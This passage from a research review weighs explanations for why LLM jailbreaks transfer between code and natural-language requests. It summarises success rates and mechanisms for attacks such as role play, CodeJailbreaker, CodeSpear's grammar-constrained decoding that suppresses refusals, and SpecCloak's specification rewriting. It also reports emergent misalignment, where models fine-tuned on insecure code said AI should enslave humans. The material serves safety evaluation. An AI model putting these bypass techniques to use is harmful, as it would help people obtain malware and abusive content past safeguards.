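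The researchers measured similarity between models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. Two models count as similar if these neighbours are mostly the same in both. For instance, a question about baking bread might be near one about yeast in both models. Since the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on how either model refuses.

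For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then checked how well an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained three models to imitate three others' answers to harmless instructions. They also trained each imitating model on its own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, although the imitator had not been trained on any of that model's responses to harmful requests.

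This is good evidence that transfer depends on how models represent text, but selection may account for some of the effect. The measure includes only attacks above a chosen strength on the imitating model, and training changes which attacks qualify. If the extra refusals made the imitating model harder to attack, the attacks that still qualified would be unusually strong and might work better on any model.

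Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize. This directly challenges mismatched generalization, but similar models could also have similar gaps in their safety training. If two models both treat an unusual form of request as harmless, an attack in that form will transfer between them, as mismatched generalization would predict.

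According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study, attacks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. The paper's explanation is that persona attacks use meanings that models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. A simpler explanation is that some models can't read the cipher. The smallest of the 20 models had half a billion parameters, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with encoded text in Wei and colleagues' earlier tests.

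If the same pattern held between kinds of request, an attack that used a false identity to obtain malware would be more likely to transfer to natural-language requests than one that relied on heavily encoded code. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured transfer between models on the same set of requests and did not compare code requests with natural-language ones.

Other work also finds that transfer depends on the attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that directly changed a language model's internal activations jailbroke that model but failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues in its abstract that such attacks transfer only when the models' internal geometries correlate. This fits Angell and colleagues' result. It also means that even if every model has a refusal direction, an attack on that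 direction in one model won't necessarily work on another.

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, used transfer for defence. They wrote about 30,000 attack prompts for three large models and tried them on six small ones with at most about a billion parameters. The attacks' success rate varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers to attacks and to harmless prompts at distinguishably different rates. A filter could therefore check the small models' draft answers before the prompt reached the large model. For two of the attack methods, this reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with a filter that checked only the prompt. The standard deviation was 32.9%, so the benefit varied widely.

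This is weak evidence on whether refusal is shared, because one of the small models, OPT-125M, has no chat safety training. An unsafe answer from it does not necessarily mean that the attack disabled anything.

### From written to spoken attacks

Transfer between text and speech is closer to transfer between code and natural language, because one model receives the same request in two forms. An omni-model handles text, sound and sometimes images in a single network. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a voice generator to convert text jailbreaks for JailbreakBench requests into speech, then played them to recent omni-models. The spoken versions worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. They also worked when the attacker could use only audio and had developed the attack on another model.

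Chen and colleagues explain this with a mathematical bound. Developers train omni-models to represent a spoken sentence much like the same sentence in writing. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the model's answer depends only on these representations, then

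|P(unsafe answer to audio) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

If δ is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.1, so an attack that works 80% of the time in text must work at least 70% of the time in speech. Once δ reaches 2, the right-hand side is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence and found that, for attacks that did transfer, it was small enough for the formula to be informative. They present close representations as sufficient for transfer, but don't claim that close representations are the only cause.

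This bound is harder to extend to code. A written attack and its spoken version have the same meaning and the same requested output, but a request for spyware and a request for a threatening letter differ in both, so their representations may not be close. The bound would apply more naturally to an attack written as code, which can request the same letter, but the divergence would have to be measured there too.

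The bound also applies to safe answers. If a model represents two forms of a request almost identically, it should refuse both about equally often, and safety training on one should protect the other. But the coding models that Young and Moody tested refused code requests less often than natural-language ones. Both kinds of refusal could still use the same mechanism, with malware requests triggering it less often. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the case that attacks carry over, because an attack could exploit the less reliable trigger for code requests without affecting natural-language requests.

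### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on code can change how it behaves in ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a set of eight questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

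This is evidence that code and conversation are not separate inside a model, because bad code changed what the model said about humans.

Evidence from fine-tuning is much weaker evidence about jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the conversation it appears in. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can gradually shift many behaviours together, but that doesn't show that one message which gets a model to write spyware will also get it to write a threatening letter.

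The behaviour that spread also differed from a jailbreak. The models trained on insecure code became more likely to give malicious answers to innocent questions, but they still refused most harmful requests, unlike a comparison model trained to comply with them. If the training had damaged a shared refusal mechanism, the insecure-code models should have complied with harmful requests much more often.

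### Predicting success on unseen attacks

The main reply to the view that refusal is shared is *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024). If all jailbreaks work in the same way, they should leave a common trace in the model's activations, and a detector trained on some attacks should detect others. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which attempts succeeded on five models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the activations at the last token of the prompt whether the attack would succeed.

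The probes worked well on attack methods included in their training data. With activations averaged over all layers as input, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On the method left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was Mistral's model, which they describe as not fine-tuned for safety. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

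They also tested whether the features the probes had found affect the model's behaviour. Changing the activations so that a probe would predict success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and changing them the other way increased refusals. This worked better with probes that could learn curved boundaries than with ones limited to a single direction. The difference-of-means method finds only a single direction, so it could miss features that need a curved boundary.

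These results make it hard to argue that all jailbreaks work the same way, but a probe can fail on new attacks even if they share a mechanism with the attacks it was trained on. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On Gemma, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 35%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying which method produced the prompt, which would not help with methods absent from its training data. Some of the tests were also small. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded on 14% of the 300 requests, so any method left out of training could supply at most 42 successes.

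The experiment also tests generalization across different attacks on the same harmful requests, whereas the question here is whether the same attack carries over from code requests to natural-language requests. A persona attack and an encoding attack could work in different ways, and each could still work on both malware and hate speech. Direct evidence against the shared view would require a probe trained on one attack against code requests to fail on the same attack against natural-language requests.

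## The view that topic and policy decide what gets through

Mismatched generalization and shared refusal both explain jailbreaks by how a model learned to refuse. A third explanation is based on the provider's policies. Providers restrict some subjects more tightly than others, and they don't enforce every rule they publish. An attack's success may therefore depend mostly on the subject of the request and how firmly the provider restricts that subject, and much less on whether the request is for code or text.

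If this view is right, an attack borrowed from malware tests should work on natural-language requests about loosely guarded subjects and mostly fail on closely guarded ones. Any gap in success rates between code and natural-language requests should also shrink when both are about the same subject.

### Eight banned topics on GPT-4

The clearest early evidence comes from Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They collected 78 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on a website and wrote five questions on each of eight topics from OpenAI's list of prohibited uses. They put every question to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 five times with each jailbreak prompt, 31,200 queries in all, and judged the answers by hand. They also put each question to GPT-4 five times without a jailbreak.

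The table shows the GPT-4 results. The last column is the share of refusals that the jailbreaks overcame, (a − p)/(1 − p), where p is the share of questions GPT-4 answered when asked plainly and a is the share it answered when asked with a jailbreak.

| Topic | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with a jailbreak | Refusals overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning and lobbying | 100% | 100% | none to overcome |
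| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% | none to overcome |
| Fraud and deception | 0% | 76% | 76% |
| Illegal activities | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Privacy violations | 4% | 70% | 69% |
| Unlicensed professional advice | 4% | 66% | 65% |
| Adult content | 20% | 69% | 62% |
| Hateful, harassing or violent content | 4% | 45% | 43% |

The sample questions in the paper all ask for advice or information, so a difference between code and text can't explain these results. The same 78 prompts overcame 76% of refusals on fraud and 43% on hateful, harassing or violent content. The plain results are less precise, because the 25 attempts per topic were five questions, each asked five times. The 20% for adult content could come from a single question that GPT-4 answered every time.

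Averages hide most of this. Over all eight topics, GPT-4 answered 29% of plain questions and 75% of jailbroken ones. Without the two topics it never refused, the figures are 5% and 66%. (The paper's text gives GPT-4's jailbroken average as 87.20%, but according to its own counts that is the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

The mix of topics in a test set can therefore produce a gap between code and text that neither format causes. Suppose half of a set of text requests concerned campaigning and half concerned hateful, harassing or violent content. At the rates in the table, jailbreaks would succeed on about 73% of the set, slightly more than on illegal activities, the category that includes malware. Text would look slightly less protected than malware, even though half of the text requests were much better protected. Young and Moody's prompt bank has this risk because its code requests and natural-language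 requests cover different subjects.

Some details suggest that the differences between topics come from the provider. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the success rate for hateful, harassing or violent content fell by 28 points, while the rates for the other five restricted topics fell by 11 to 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 understands meaning better and so recognizes more attacks, but this alone doesn't explain why the rate fell so much more for one topic than for the rest. They also tried their questions on two sizes of LLaMA, an early Meta model, and found no restrictions. Every attempt succeeded, so there were no differences between topics.

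GPT-4's strictness didn't match the legal penalties either. Among the topics it restricted, GPT-4 was least strict about fraud and most strict about harmful content, but the paper's example statutes carry up to 30 years in prison for fraud and civil penalties for harmful content. The researchers note that they are not lawyers, and one statute per topic is a rough guide. Still, the order seems to reflect a company's priorities more than legal severity.

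However, the kind of attack mattered too. In the paper's breakdown by prompt type, role-play prompts succeeded in 83% of attempts on the six restricted topics, and prompts that asked the model to run a program succeeded in 59%. For role play, the easiest and hardest of those topics were only about 15 points apart, less than the 24-point gap between the two kinds of prompt. The program figure comes from only 50 attempts per topic, compared with 1,750 for role play, and ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the topic view. It also fits poorly with mismatched generalization, because the code-form attack did worse.

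### Rules that nobody enforced

The 100% rates may not be failures. One of the campaigning questions asked how best to target young voters. According to the paper's summary, OpenAI's policy prohibited producing campaign material in bulk, tailoring it to particular groups, and building chatbots or other products for campaigning and lobbying. General advice to one person arguably breaks none of those rules.

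A high success rate can therefore mean that a safeguard failed, that the company never enforced its rule, or that the rule didn't cover the question. Only the first is a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues partly recognize this. They write that the two topics seemed unrestricted, and at one point decline to draw conclusions about them, but they still include both in their averages.

*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, then compared the written policies of four chatbot services with their actual behaviour. The researchers sorted the prohibited uses into ten topics, wrote five questions per topic and checked whether each service answered them. All four services prohibited and refused illegal uses, harmful or abusive content, adult content and violations of privacy, but they differed on the other six topics.

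| Topic | OpenAI | Google Bard | Bing Chat | Baidu's Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Rule, not enforced | No rule, answered | No rule, answered | No rule, refused |
| Unlicensed legal, medical or financial advice | Rule, enforced | No rule, answered | No rule, answered | No rule, answered |
| High-risk government decisions | Rule, not enforced | No rule, answered | No rule, answered | Rule, enforced |
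| Misleading content | No rule, answered | Rule, not enforced | Rule, not enforced | Rule, enforced |
| Inappropriate content | No rule, answered | Rule, enforced | Rule, not enforced | Rule, enforced |
| National security and unity | No rule, answered | No rule, answered | No rule, answered | Rule, enforced |

In five of these 24 cases, a service had a rule on the topic but answered anyway. In another, Ernie refused questions about campaigning although its policy did not mention the topic. The table shows that a written policy can be a poor predictor of what a model will refuse, but it is no guide to current policies because these services have since changed or disappeared.

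The comparison between topics is weak because some of the questions are mild and others are plainly harmful. The paper's sample question on campaigning asks how to win over swing voters in a close election, which political consultants discuss openly. The one on unlicensed advice asks how to structure the legal defence of a company accused of pollution, while the one on illegal uses is about robbing a bank. If the researchers had asked for thousands of messages tailored to individual voters, OpenAI's models might have refused, and campaigning would have looked like an enforced topic.

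Results also depend on how researchers define topics. Liu and colleagues grouped disinformation with fraud, using a question about an investment scam as the sample, and GPT-4 answered none of the 25 plain questions in that category. Deng and colleagues treated misleading content as its own topic, and their sample question asks for the argument that climate change might be a hoax. They found that OpenAI had no rule against such content and that its models answered the questions. Someone who read only the category names could conclude that OpenAI both blocked and allowed disinformation in the same year.

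One remedy, proposed by Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbreak-Zero*, is to start from a written policy for each category of harm and count an attack as successful only if the answer violates that policy. Advice about swing voters would then count only if it broke the rule on elections. They criticize tests built from a fixed list of harmful examples because such a list can't cover every risk and goes out of date when policies change, and because a developer can train a model to refuse the listed examples without making it safer in general.

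This would catch many harmless answers that current tests may count as jailbreaks. But Hu and colleagues take their 14 categories from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, so using them on another company's model tests whether that model follows Meta's policy. A high success rate on a topic could still mean that the other company chose to allow it.

### The provider and the topic

Deng and colleagues also tested existing jailbreaks on the four topics that every service restricted, which avoids the problem of unenforced rules. They used 85 prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat.

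| Service | Adult | Harmful | Privacy | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.53% | 14.29% | 24.88% | 21.76% |
| GPT-4 | 7.65% | 4.41% | 9.71% | 6.76% |
| Bard | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.65% | 0.53% |
| Bing Chat | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.76% | 0.88% |

(The rates may be too high. The paper describes a design with 4,250 attempts per cell, but its percentages imply 1,700. Since every cell has the same divisor, the comparisons between cells still hold.)

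On the two GPT models, jailbreaks succeeded about twice as often on the easiest topic as on the hardest. The difference between services was far larger, and GPT-3.5's average success rate was about 50 times Bard's. Part of this gap is probably because many of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, although the researchers substituted the name of each service. They also infer that Bard and Bing Chat filtered answers as the model produced them, an additional defence that works on all four topics.

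These results support the view's claim about policy much more than its claim about topic. A provider's actions can have a very large effect, but the largest effect here came from a defence that covered every topic tested, rather than from a decision to protect one topic more than another. Harmful content was the hardest topic to jailbreak on both GPT models, as it was in the earlier study, so the order of topics is somewhat stable. On Bard and Bing Chat, each topic had between two and 15 successes, which is too few to rank the topics reliably.

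The rates differed greatly between the two studies. GPT-4 answered 45% to 70% of jailbroken questions on the corresponding topics in the earlier study and 4% to 10% in this one, although both date from 2023 and the second took some of its prompts from the first. Deng and colleagues think that providers had added undisclosed defences in the meantime.

### Requests that are hard on every model

Topic comparisons depend on how researchers group requests. Ranking individual requests by difficulty avoids this. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did so for 159 HarmBench requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack repeats a request with random surface changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The number of attempts a request needs is a measure of its difficulty.

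The ranking was similar across models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Repeated runs on a single model, GPT-4o mini, gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, only slightly higher than those between models from different companies. The main exception was a model with an added defence called circuit breaking, whose correlations with the others were 0.3 to 0.5.

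Hughes and colleagues also found that the difficulty of getting a request past a model was moderately correlated across text, images and speech. This is good evidence that some of the difficulty comes from the request itself, whatever its form, as the topic view predicts.

It is weaker evidence about policy. If each company set its own priorities, the requests that are hard to get through should differ between companies' models. But the companies may have had similar priorities, and HarmBench would tend to bring out the similarity because its designers worked from a summary of four companies' policies. A request could also be hard for reasons unrelated to any safeguard, for instance because even a model that doesn't refuse has trouble answering it. The analysis ranks individual requests without grouping them by topic, so it can't show which explanation is right.

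The same paper contains the best-known evidence against a link between attacks and topics. Hughes and colleagues looked for a relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, for example whether changing a recording's speed helped especially with questions about hacking. They report no significant relationship.

The main test used spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers described each successful attempt by six settings, such as speed, pitch and background noise, and sorted the attempts into five clusters. They then plotted the requests by meaning and coloured each one by cluster. If certain changes suited certain subjects, the colours should have grouped together, but they did not. For written requests, the researchers asked models to describe lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, and the descriptions revealed no difference either. Neither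 analysis involved a formal statistical test, so "no significant relationship" means that no pattern was visible.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict success from the six settings and an encoding of the original recording. It scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and slightly higher, 0.68, without the recording. These scores don't show that content is irrelevant, because the data had equal numbers of successes and failures for every request, so knowing the request alone could not help. The recording could help only in combination with the settings, such as when a change worked on one request and failed on another.

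The finding of Hughes and colleagues is evidence against the idea that each topic needs its own attack, but some topics could still be harder than others. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of fraud requests and 20% of harassment requests, and a second succeeds on 30% and 10%. Both attacks succeed three times as often on fraud, but the first is the better choice for both topics, so an analysis of which attack suits which topic would miss the difference between topics.

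Even the narrower conclusion may not extend to other kinds of attack. The changes were random and succeeded largely by luck. When the researchers replayed recordings that had worked once, they got a harmful answer only about 15% of the time. By contrast, a false identity or a code-form attack changes the apparent purpose of a request, and might work better on some subjects than on others.

### Attacks chosen on other subjects

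In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (June 2026), Shukla, Ritik and colleagues tested this with 70 known jailbreaks that people had deliberately designed. They used 15 models with downloadable weights and requests from six subject areas: finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm. They compared six automatic methods of learning which attacks to use on a model. In one experiment, each method learned from five of the areas and was tested on the sixth. The average success rate was within about six percentage points of the rate when the methods learned from all six areas.

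A good choice of attack for one subject was therefore usually a good choice for another. This is mildly encouraging for an attacker moving from code to text, since experience with malware requests might help in choosing an attack for another subject.

How much subject areas differed depended on the attack method. With one of the most successful methods, the success rate ranged from 81.8% on healthcare to 87.6% on finance, with cybersecurity at 83.4%. With the least successful, it ranged from 31.3% on cybersecurity to 60.8% on finance. Part of the reason may be that a strong attack succeeds so often that there is little room for subjects to differ. Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as a wider range of subjects reduced the success of EquaCode far more than that of the stronger CodeMimicry.

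Other factors mattered at least as much. With no jailbreak, the models answered 50% of requests phrased in technical language and 39% of simpler ones. Some of the best attacks overall, including one that averaged 73% across the 15 models, reached only about 6% on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The developer made more difference than the subject, as in the 2023 comparison of chatbots.

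However, these models are an imperfect test of the view. Anyone can run them without the filters and account bans that a company can add to its own service, so topic-specific restrictions may be weaker here than in commercial products. Shukla and colleagues also do not report code requests and natural-language requests separately, so the 83.4% success rate on cybersecurity could combine two very different rates or two identical ones.

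## Tests of the same attacks on code and on text

Some studies separate code requests from natural-language requests, either by testing attacks only on malware requests or by using attacks written as code to get harmful text. The evidence with the best baselines concerns text attacks on requests for programs, the reverse of the transfer this report covers. It still shows what can go wrong when the attack stays the same and the requested output changes.

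### Text attacks on malware requests

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) tried several known jailbreaks on plain malware requests, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. The table gives averages for five models accessed through commercial services: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and two MiniMax models. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it carried out any part of the harmful request. In a second, stricter judgement, it decided whether the code did what was requested, but nobody ran the code.

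| Method | Made for | Attack success rate | Gain in points | Code judged to do what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 22.00% | | 11.04% |
| Role play | Text | 13.82% | −8.18 | 6.48% |
| Translation into Swahili | Text | 24.23% | +2.23 | 11.28% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Text | 32.69% | +10.69 | 16.22% |
| CodeJailbreaker | Code | 39.95% | +17.95 | 20.40% |
| CodeSpear | Code | 67.39% | +45.39 | 36.62% |

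Role play made these models less likely to write malware than they were with no attack at all.

Zhang and colleagues introduce CodeSpear, an attack that uses a setting that restricts a model's output to valid code. Programmers normally use this setting to prevent syntax errors, but it also stops the model from refusing in words. GPT-5 often avoided complying by writing a program that did nothing, while the other models mostly wrote at least part of the requested code.

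CodeJailbreaker's advantage over the attacks made for text depends on the test set, although both attacks made for code seem at first to beat all of them. On the RMCBench requests, CodeJailbreaker raised the average success rate by 23 points, while PAIR, an attack made for text, raised it by 2. On the MalwareBench requests, CodeJailbreaker raised it by 13 points and PAIR by 19, so an attack made for text can apparently do better on malware requests than one made for code. CodeJailbreaker's designers had tested it on RMCBench, so it may suit that set particularly well.

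### Attacks that spoil the program

Zhang and colleagues argue that general jailbreaks get weak results because writing malware takes more skill than answering most other harmful requests, and some attacks impair the model's skill. PAIR, for example, involves several rounds of conversation, and earlier research found that models perform worse over many rounds.

They give this explanation for a second group of models, five Qwen and Llama models that they ran themselves, and their results for that group can be used to test it. If an attack impairs skill, the model should still attempt the program but less often produce one that does what was asked. The results for PAIR fit this well. Averaged over the two test sets, its success rate on these models was 53%, close to the 55% for plain requests, but the share of requests that led to a program that did what was asked fell from 37% to 16%. As a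 share of successes, such programs fell from about two thirds to less than a third.

Role play doesn't fit the explanation. It produced fewer programs than plain requests did, with a success rate of 44% on the same models, but nearly three quarters of those programs did what was asked, a slightly higher share than for plain requests. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, success on the RMCBench requests fell from 27% to under 1%, which looks much more like the model recognizing a familiar attack than losing the ability to program.

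The explanation also fails for the commercial models, where half of the successful attacks produced output that did what was asked, with or without PAIR. These models are probably capable enough to handle the extra conversation.

The loss of skill matters for transfer because one serious mistake can stop a program from working, while a badly written threatening letter is still a threat. A text attack can therefore fail on malware requests even if it disables refusal completely, and this failure wouldn't show that refusal is stronger for code. An attack that produces working malware has left the model's abilities mostly intact, so if it fails on text, loss of skill is an unlikely reason.

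Role play has had better results elsewhere. Chen and colleagues illustrate RMCBench with a case in which ChatGPT-4 wrote a malicious program after the user reworded the request and added a jailbreak. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CodeJailbreaker, used a popular jailbreak template as a comparison, and the template's effect varied widely between models. It raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on Qwen-plus and from 62% to 91% on DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it from 36% to 23% on GPT-4. On two small coding models it lowered the average from 44% to 11%. Role play therefore seems to have carried over from text to code on some 2024 models but to have lowered the success rate on others, including the newer ones that Zhang and colleagues tested.

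### CodeJailbreaker

CodeJailbreaker is the obvious attack to test for transfer from code to text, because its designers made it for malware requests and it works fairly well on them. It gives the model an innocent instruction to do routine work on a software project, and puts the harmful purpose in the background material about that project.

Ouyang and colleagues tried it on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two coding models. They used three kinds of request from RMCBench, which differ in how much of the program the user supplies.

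| Task | Requests | Plain request | CodeJailbreaker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | 182 | 49.37% | 79.12% | +29.75 |
| Write the body of a function | 36 | 75.39% | 92.06% | +16.67 |
| Fill a gap in a program | 64 | 96.20% | 98.21% | +2.01 |

The last row has the highest success rate but gives the least evidence that the attack works, because models filled gaps in malicious programs nearly every time without it. An attack can't add much to a rate that is already close to 100%, which makes its gains on code hard to compare with its gains on text. For example, if CodeJailbreaker raised the success rate on text requests by 20 points, that would be more than its gain in the last two rows and less than its gain in the first.

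The attack did worst on CodeLlama-13B, where it lowered the success rate for whole programs from 50% to 45%. The two coding models agreed to help but left the function empty 97 times in total, compared with 16 times for the other five models combined. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the developers gave coding models special protection for this task. Another possibility is that small models lost track of a long prompt.

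They argue that the attack works because safety training mostly teaches models to look for harm in the instruction itself, so a model may miss a harmful purpose that appears elsewhere. This explanation is not specific to code, and their example of safety training, taken from a public dataset, is a question about political figures in ordinary English. If they are right, the attack should also work on requests for text. A model that misses a request for spyware in background material should also miss a request for a threatening letter.

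Nobody seems to have tested the method on requests for text. Ouyang and colleagues tested it only on programs, and so did Zhang and colleagues when they used it for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues also left most general jailbreaks out of their own comparison because, they said, methods for getting harmful text do not apply to malware. The results for PAIR on MalwareBench suggest that these methods do apply, at least sometimes.

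### Harmful text from coding tools

There is much more evidence on code-form attacks, which are also in the top right cell. In *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether tools that complete a programmer's code would also produce harmful text. They had GPT-4 write 80 requests based on OpenAI's usage policy, 20 each on illegal activity, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. They put the requests into code, ran them five times on GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q and three GPT models, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

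| Attack | Copilot | Amazon Q | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play, no code | not tested | not tested | 62.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| CodeAttack | 40.0% | 1.3% | 56.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Simple code form | 99.4% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 23.8% | 36.5% |
| More elaborate code form | 41.3% | 22.3% | 33.8% | 16.3% | 41.3% |

The paper contrasts the 99.4% on Copilot with the 18.8% and 0% for role play on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both the attack and the system differ in that comparison, so it can't show that code form is responsible. The last three columns are a better test because they compare attacks on the same model. On GPT-4o, all three code-form attacks clearly beat role play. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the best code-form attack is only about six points ahead of role play, and the worst is behind it.

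One of the smaller experiments fits poorly with the view that these attacks work by keeping the model acting as a programming tool. When a short cue encouraging the tool to start answering was removed from the simple attack, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on Copilot and from 46.3% to 5.0% on Amazon Q. Cheng and colleagues found that without the cue the tools mostly replied with ordinary code, and that the cue moved them back towards answering like a chatbot. Harmful text therefore appeared when the tools behaved less like programming tools. A defender of mismatched generalization could reply that the input was still code, and that safety training failed to make the model recognize it in either case.

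The GPT models resisted hate speech better than the other three categories, and Amazon Q often stopped partway through its answer when the request was pornographic. The study included no set of malware requests and gives no success rate for the same 80 requests in plain English. It therefore shows that attacks in code form can produce hate speech and other harmful text, but not how much the code form contributed to their success or whether the same attacks would have worked better on malware requests.

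In *MultiCodeAttack*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to covering both columns of the table with one method. Their attack chooses among templates in several programming languages and revises them based on the model's responses. They tested it on eight models for harmful text and eleven for malicious code. It produced between 28.23% and 832.59% more harmful text than earlier jailbreaks, and up to 136.22% more malicious code.

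These are relative gains, so they depend heavily on the earlier method's success rate. An increase of 832.59% means a rate about 9.3 times as high, so the earlier method can't have succeeded more than 10.7% of the time, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. The rate could have gone from 2% to 19%, or from 10% to 93%. The 136.22% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 24%, or from 40% to 94%. The larger relative gain on text therefore doesn't show that the attack works better on text. Ouyang and colleagues' gain of 30 percentage points for whole programs is also a relative gain of 60%, which sounds larger.

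The method also adapts as it runs, so the templates that work on text may not be the ones that work on malware. Sun and colleagues have therefore shown that one procedure can find attacks of both kinds, which leaves open whether any single attack works on both.

The blog article *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) reports that Kumar and Maple found models producing content they refuse in chat 816 times out of 816 when the request was spread over an ordinary coding session. This would be a direct comparison between chat and code, but the report is second-hand and needs confirmation from the original paper. Even if confirmed, the result concerns an attack in code form and doesn't show whether attacks that work on malware requests also work in conversation.

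With results from these studies, the table from the beginning looks like this.

| | Request for a program | Request for text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack made for code | CodeJailbreaker: 39.95%, against 22.00% for plain requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Code-form attacks: 1.3% to 99.4%, no rate for plain requests (Cheng and colleagues). Malware attack reused unchanged: no result |
| Attack made for text | Role play: 13.82%, against 22.00% for plain requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Role play: 0% to 62.3%, no rate for plain requests (Cheng and colleagues) |

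The bottom row uses the same role-play method for text and malware, but on different models and in studies two years apart. Role play scored 0% for text on GPT-4o and about 25% for malware on GPT-5. The higher score doesn't mean that role play works better on malware, because GPT-5 complied with 32% of the malware requests without an attack.

### Running the program

Zhang and colleagues relied on a judge model, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, verified successes by running the generated programs. Their attack rewrites a malware request as an engineering specification. They ran each program for up to 20 seconds in an isolated environment without internet access, and recorded what it did to files, processes and network connections. A program counted as a success only if it ran to the end and did what a checklist specified for its type of malware.

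Eight models each received the 160 RedCode-Gen requests, for a total of 1,280 attempts. Of these, 370 (29%) produced working malware and 132 (10%) ended in a refusal. The remaining 778 (61%) did neither, so if every attempt that wasn't refused were counted as a success, most of those successes would not be working malware.

OpenAI's o4-mini refused 46 of the 160 requests. The attack success rate on this model is 71% (114 requests) if every non-refusal counts as a success, 67% (107) by a judge-based criterion, and 33% (53) if the program had to work when Chen and colleagues ran it. Nearly all of the drop is between the last two measures.

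Attacks lose different shares of their successes in this way, so comparisons between them don't hold. Some attacks avoid refusal without getting anything useful. The table gives a few cases from the same study. The last two rows use 182 RMCBench requests, and the others use RedCode-Gen.

| Model | Attack | Refusals | Working malicious programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | AdvPrompter | 20 of 160 | 0 |
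| GPT-5.6-terra | QueryAttack | 77 of 160 | 11 |
| Kimi2.7-Code | AutoDAN | 13 of 160 | 0 |
| Kimi2.7-Code | SpecCloak | 74 of 160 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | FlipAttack | 8 of 182 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | SpecCloak | 6 of 182 | 69 |

On GPT-5.6-terra, AdvPrompter, which adds readable text composed by another model, drew far fewer refusals than QueryAttack but produced no working programs, while QueryAttack produced some. The ranking of the two attacks also reverses on Kimi2.7-Code when we count working programs instead of refusals. On DeepSeek-Coder-33B, two attacks drew almost the same number of refusals, but one produced 23 times as many working programs as the other.

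With FlipAttack, the weaker of those two, the model has to decode the disguised request before it can start writing the program. That fits Zhang and colleagues' idea about impaired skill. The evidence for that idea is better here than in their own results because the programs were run.

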